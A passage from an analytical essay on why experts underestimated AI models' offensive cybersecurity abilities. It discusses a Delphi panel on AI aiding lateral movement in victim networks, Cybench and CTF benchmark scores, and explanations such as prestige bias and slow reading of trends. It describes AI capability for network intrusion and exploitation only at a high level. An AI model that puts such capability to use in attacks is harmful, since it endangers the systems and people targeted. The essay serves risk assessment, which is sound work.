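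The most relevant disagreement was about moving through a victim's network. Some experts argued that AI wouldn't help much because surpassing humans at this was very difficult, which is the reasoning the yardstick claim describes. But the question was how much AI would help a medium-sized gang, whose skill may be far below the human limit, so AI didn't need to surpass the best people. Other members replied that the hardest Cybench tasks take people hours of trial and error, and that a model able to do such work would help considerably. Still others warned, as Heelan later did, that trial and error could set off alarms.

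The study also shows how hard it was to keep such estimates current. Cybench's public leaderboard still ranked o3-mini first with 22.5 percent, although Anthropic had reported 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most of the same tasks. Murray and colleagues noticed this and used Anthropic's result. But the experts had rated only five tasks, with large gaps in difficulty between them. The hardest one that the researchers were confident current models could solve had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, which was also the limit of the best models in the original Cybench tests of 2024. The panel's figure for "current" AI in late 2025 was therefore partly based on an ability that models already had a year earlier. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

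### Prestige and the other explanations

Much of the doubt up to the middle of 2025 came from sound reasoning about weak models. Most AI-written reports to curl were worthless, and Jericho had received reports of flaws in files that didn't exist. Practitioners who tried these tools and found them poor were right. But the tools' weakness at the time doesn't explain why some people, such as Robinson, expected it to last for years.

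Slow reading of trends explains that better. More than 15 months passed between the NCSC's two assessments. At the pace AISI has measured since late 2024, the length of task a model can complete grows roughly tenfold in that time. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's score on a set of CTFs also rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, an increase that anyone relying on the summer results would have missed. In log-odds, it is about as large as the gain on Cybench over the whole of 2025, although the tests differ. OpenAI connected its models' progress with their ability to work alone for longer, "paving the way for brute force attacks".

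A lack of good measurements made trends harder to see. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the benchmarks for each stage of an attack. On these tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as good as an ordinary practitioner at exploiting vulnerabilities, but not as good as an expert. Several later stages, including getting into a system and controlling it, had very few tests, and their quality was poor. In January 2026 Heelan was still complaining that CTFs and old flaws revealed little about performance on hard targets. He asked AI companies to use very large amounts of computation on targets such as Linux and Firefox and to publish the results, even if the work produced no exploits.

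A lack of measurements can explain why experts disagreed widely, but not why most of their errors were in the same direction. Experts without test results have to rely on a general impression of what is hard, so the lack of measurements may have let prestige influence their judgment more.

Commercial interest affected opinions less directly. Companies that sell security products or AI models usually gain by making AI sound powerful, which should raise expectations but also makes accurate warnings easier to dismiss. The journalist Phil Muncaster points out in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning* (2024) that it is hard to tell real threats from hype when security vendors drive the discussion. Stenberg expressed this kind of suspicion when he called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing". Bug-bounty platforms have the opposite incentive, because they depend on human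 hunters. Neither incentive applies to the NCSC, which was also cautious.

Some evidence supports the prestige explanation. Experienced exploit writers expected less from certain V8 flaws than Mythos Preview achieved, some of the Delphi panel compared AI with the limit of human ability, and NCC Group assumed in its argument that the best attackers' secret methods mattered a great deal. All these opinions concern exploitation or work inside a network, where progress came later than in discovery. Elite skill was a reasonable guide to which tasks would be hardest for AI, but it led some people to expect those tasks to stay hard for longer than they did.

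The prestige explanation has little support for vulnerability discovery. Google's researchers compared Big Sleep with a fuzzer, Heelan relied on o3's success rate, and Ryan's objection concerned how language models work. None of them argued that AI would find few flaws because the best human hackers were hard to match.
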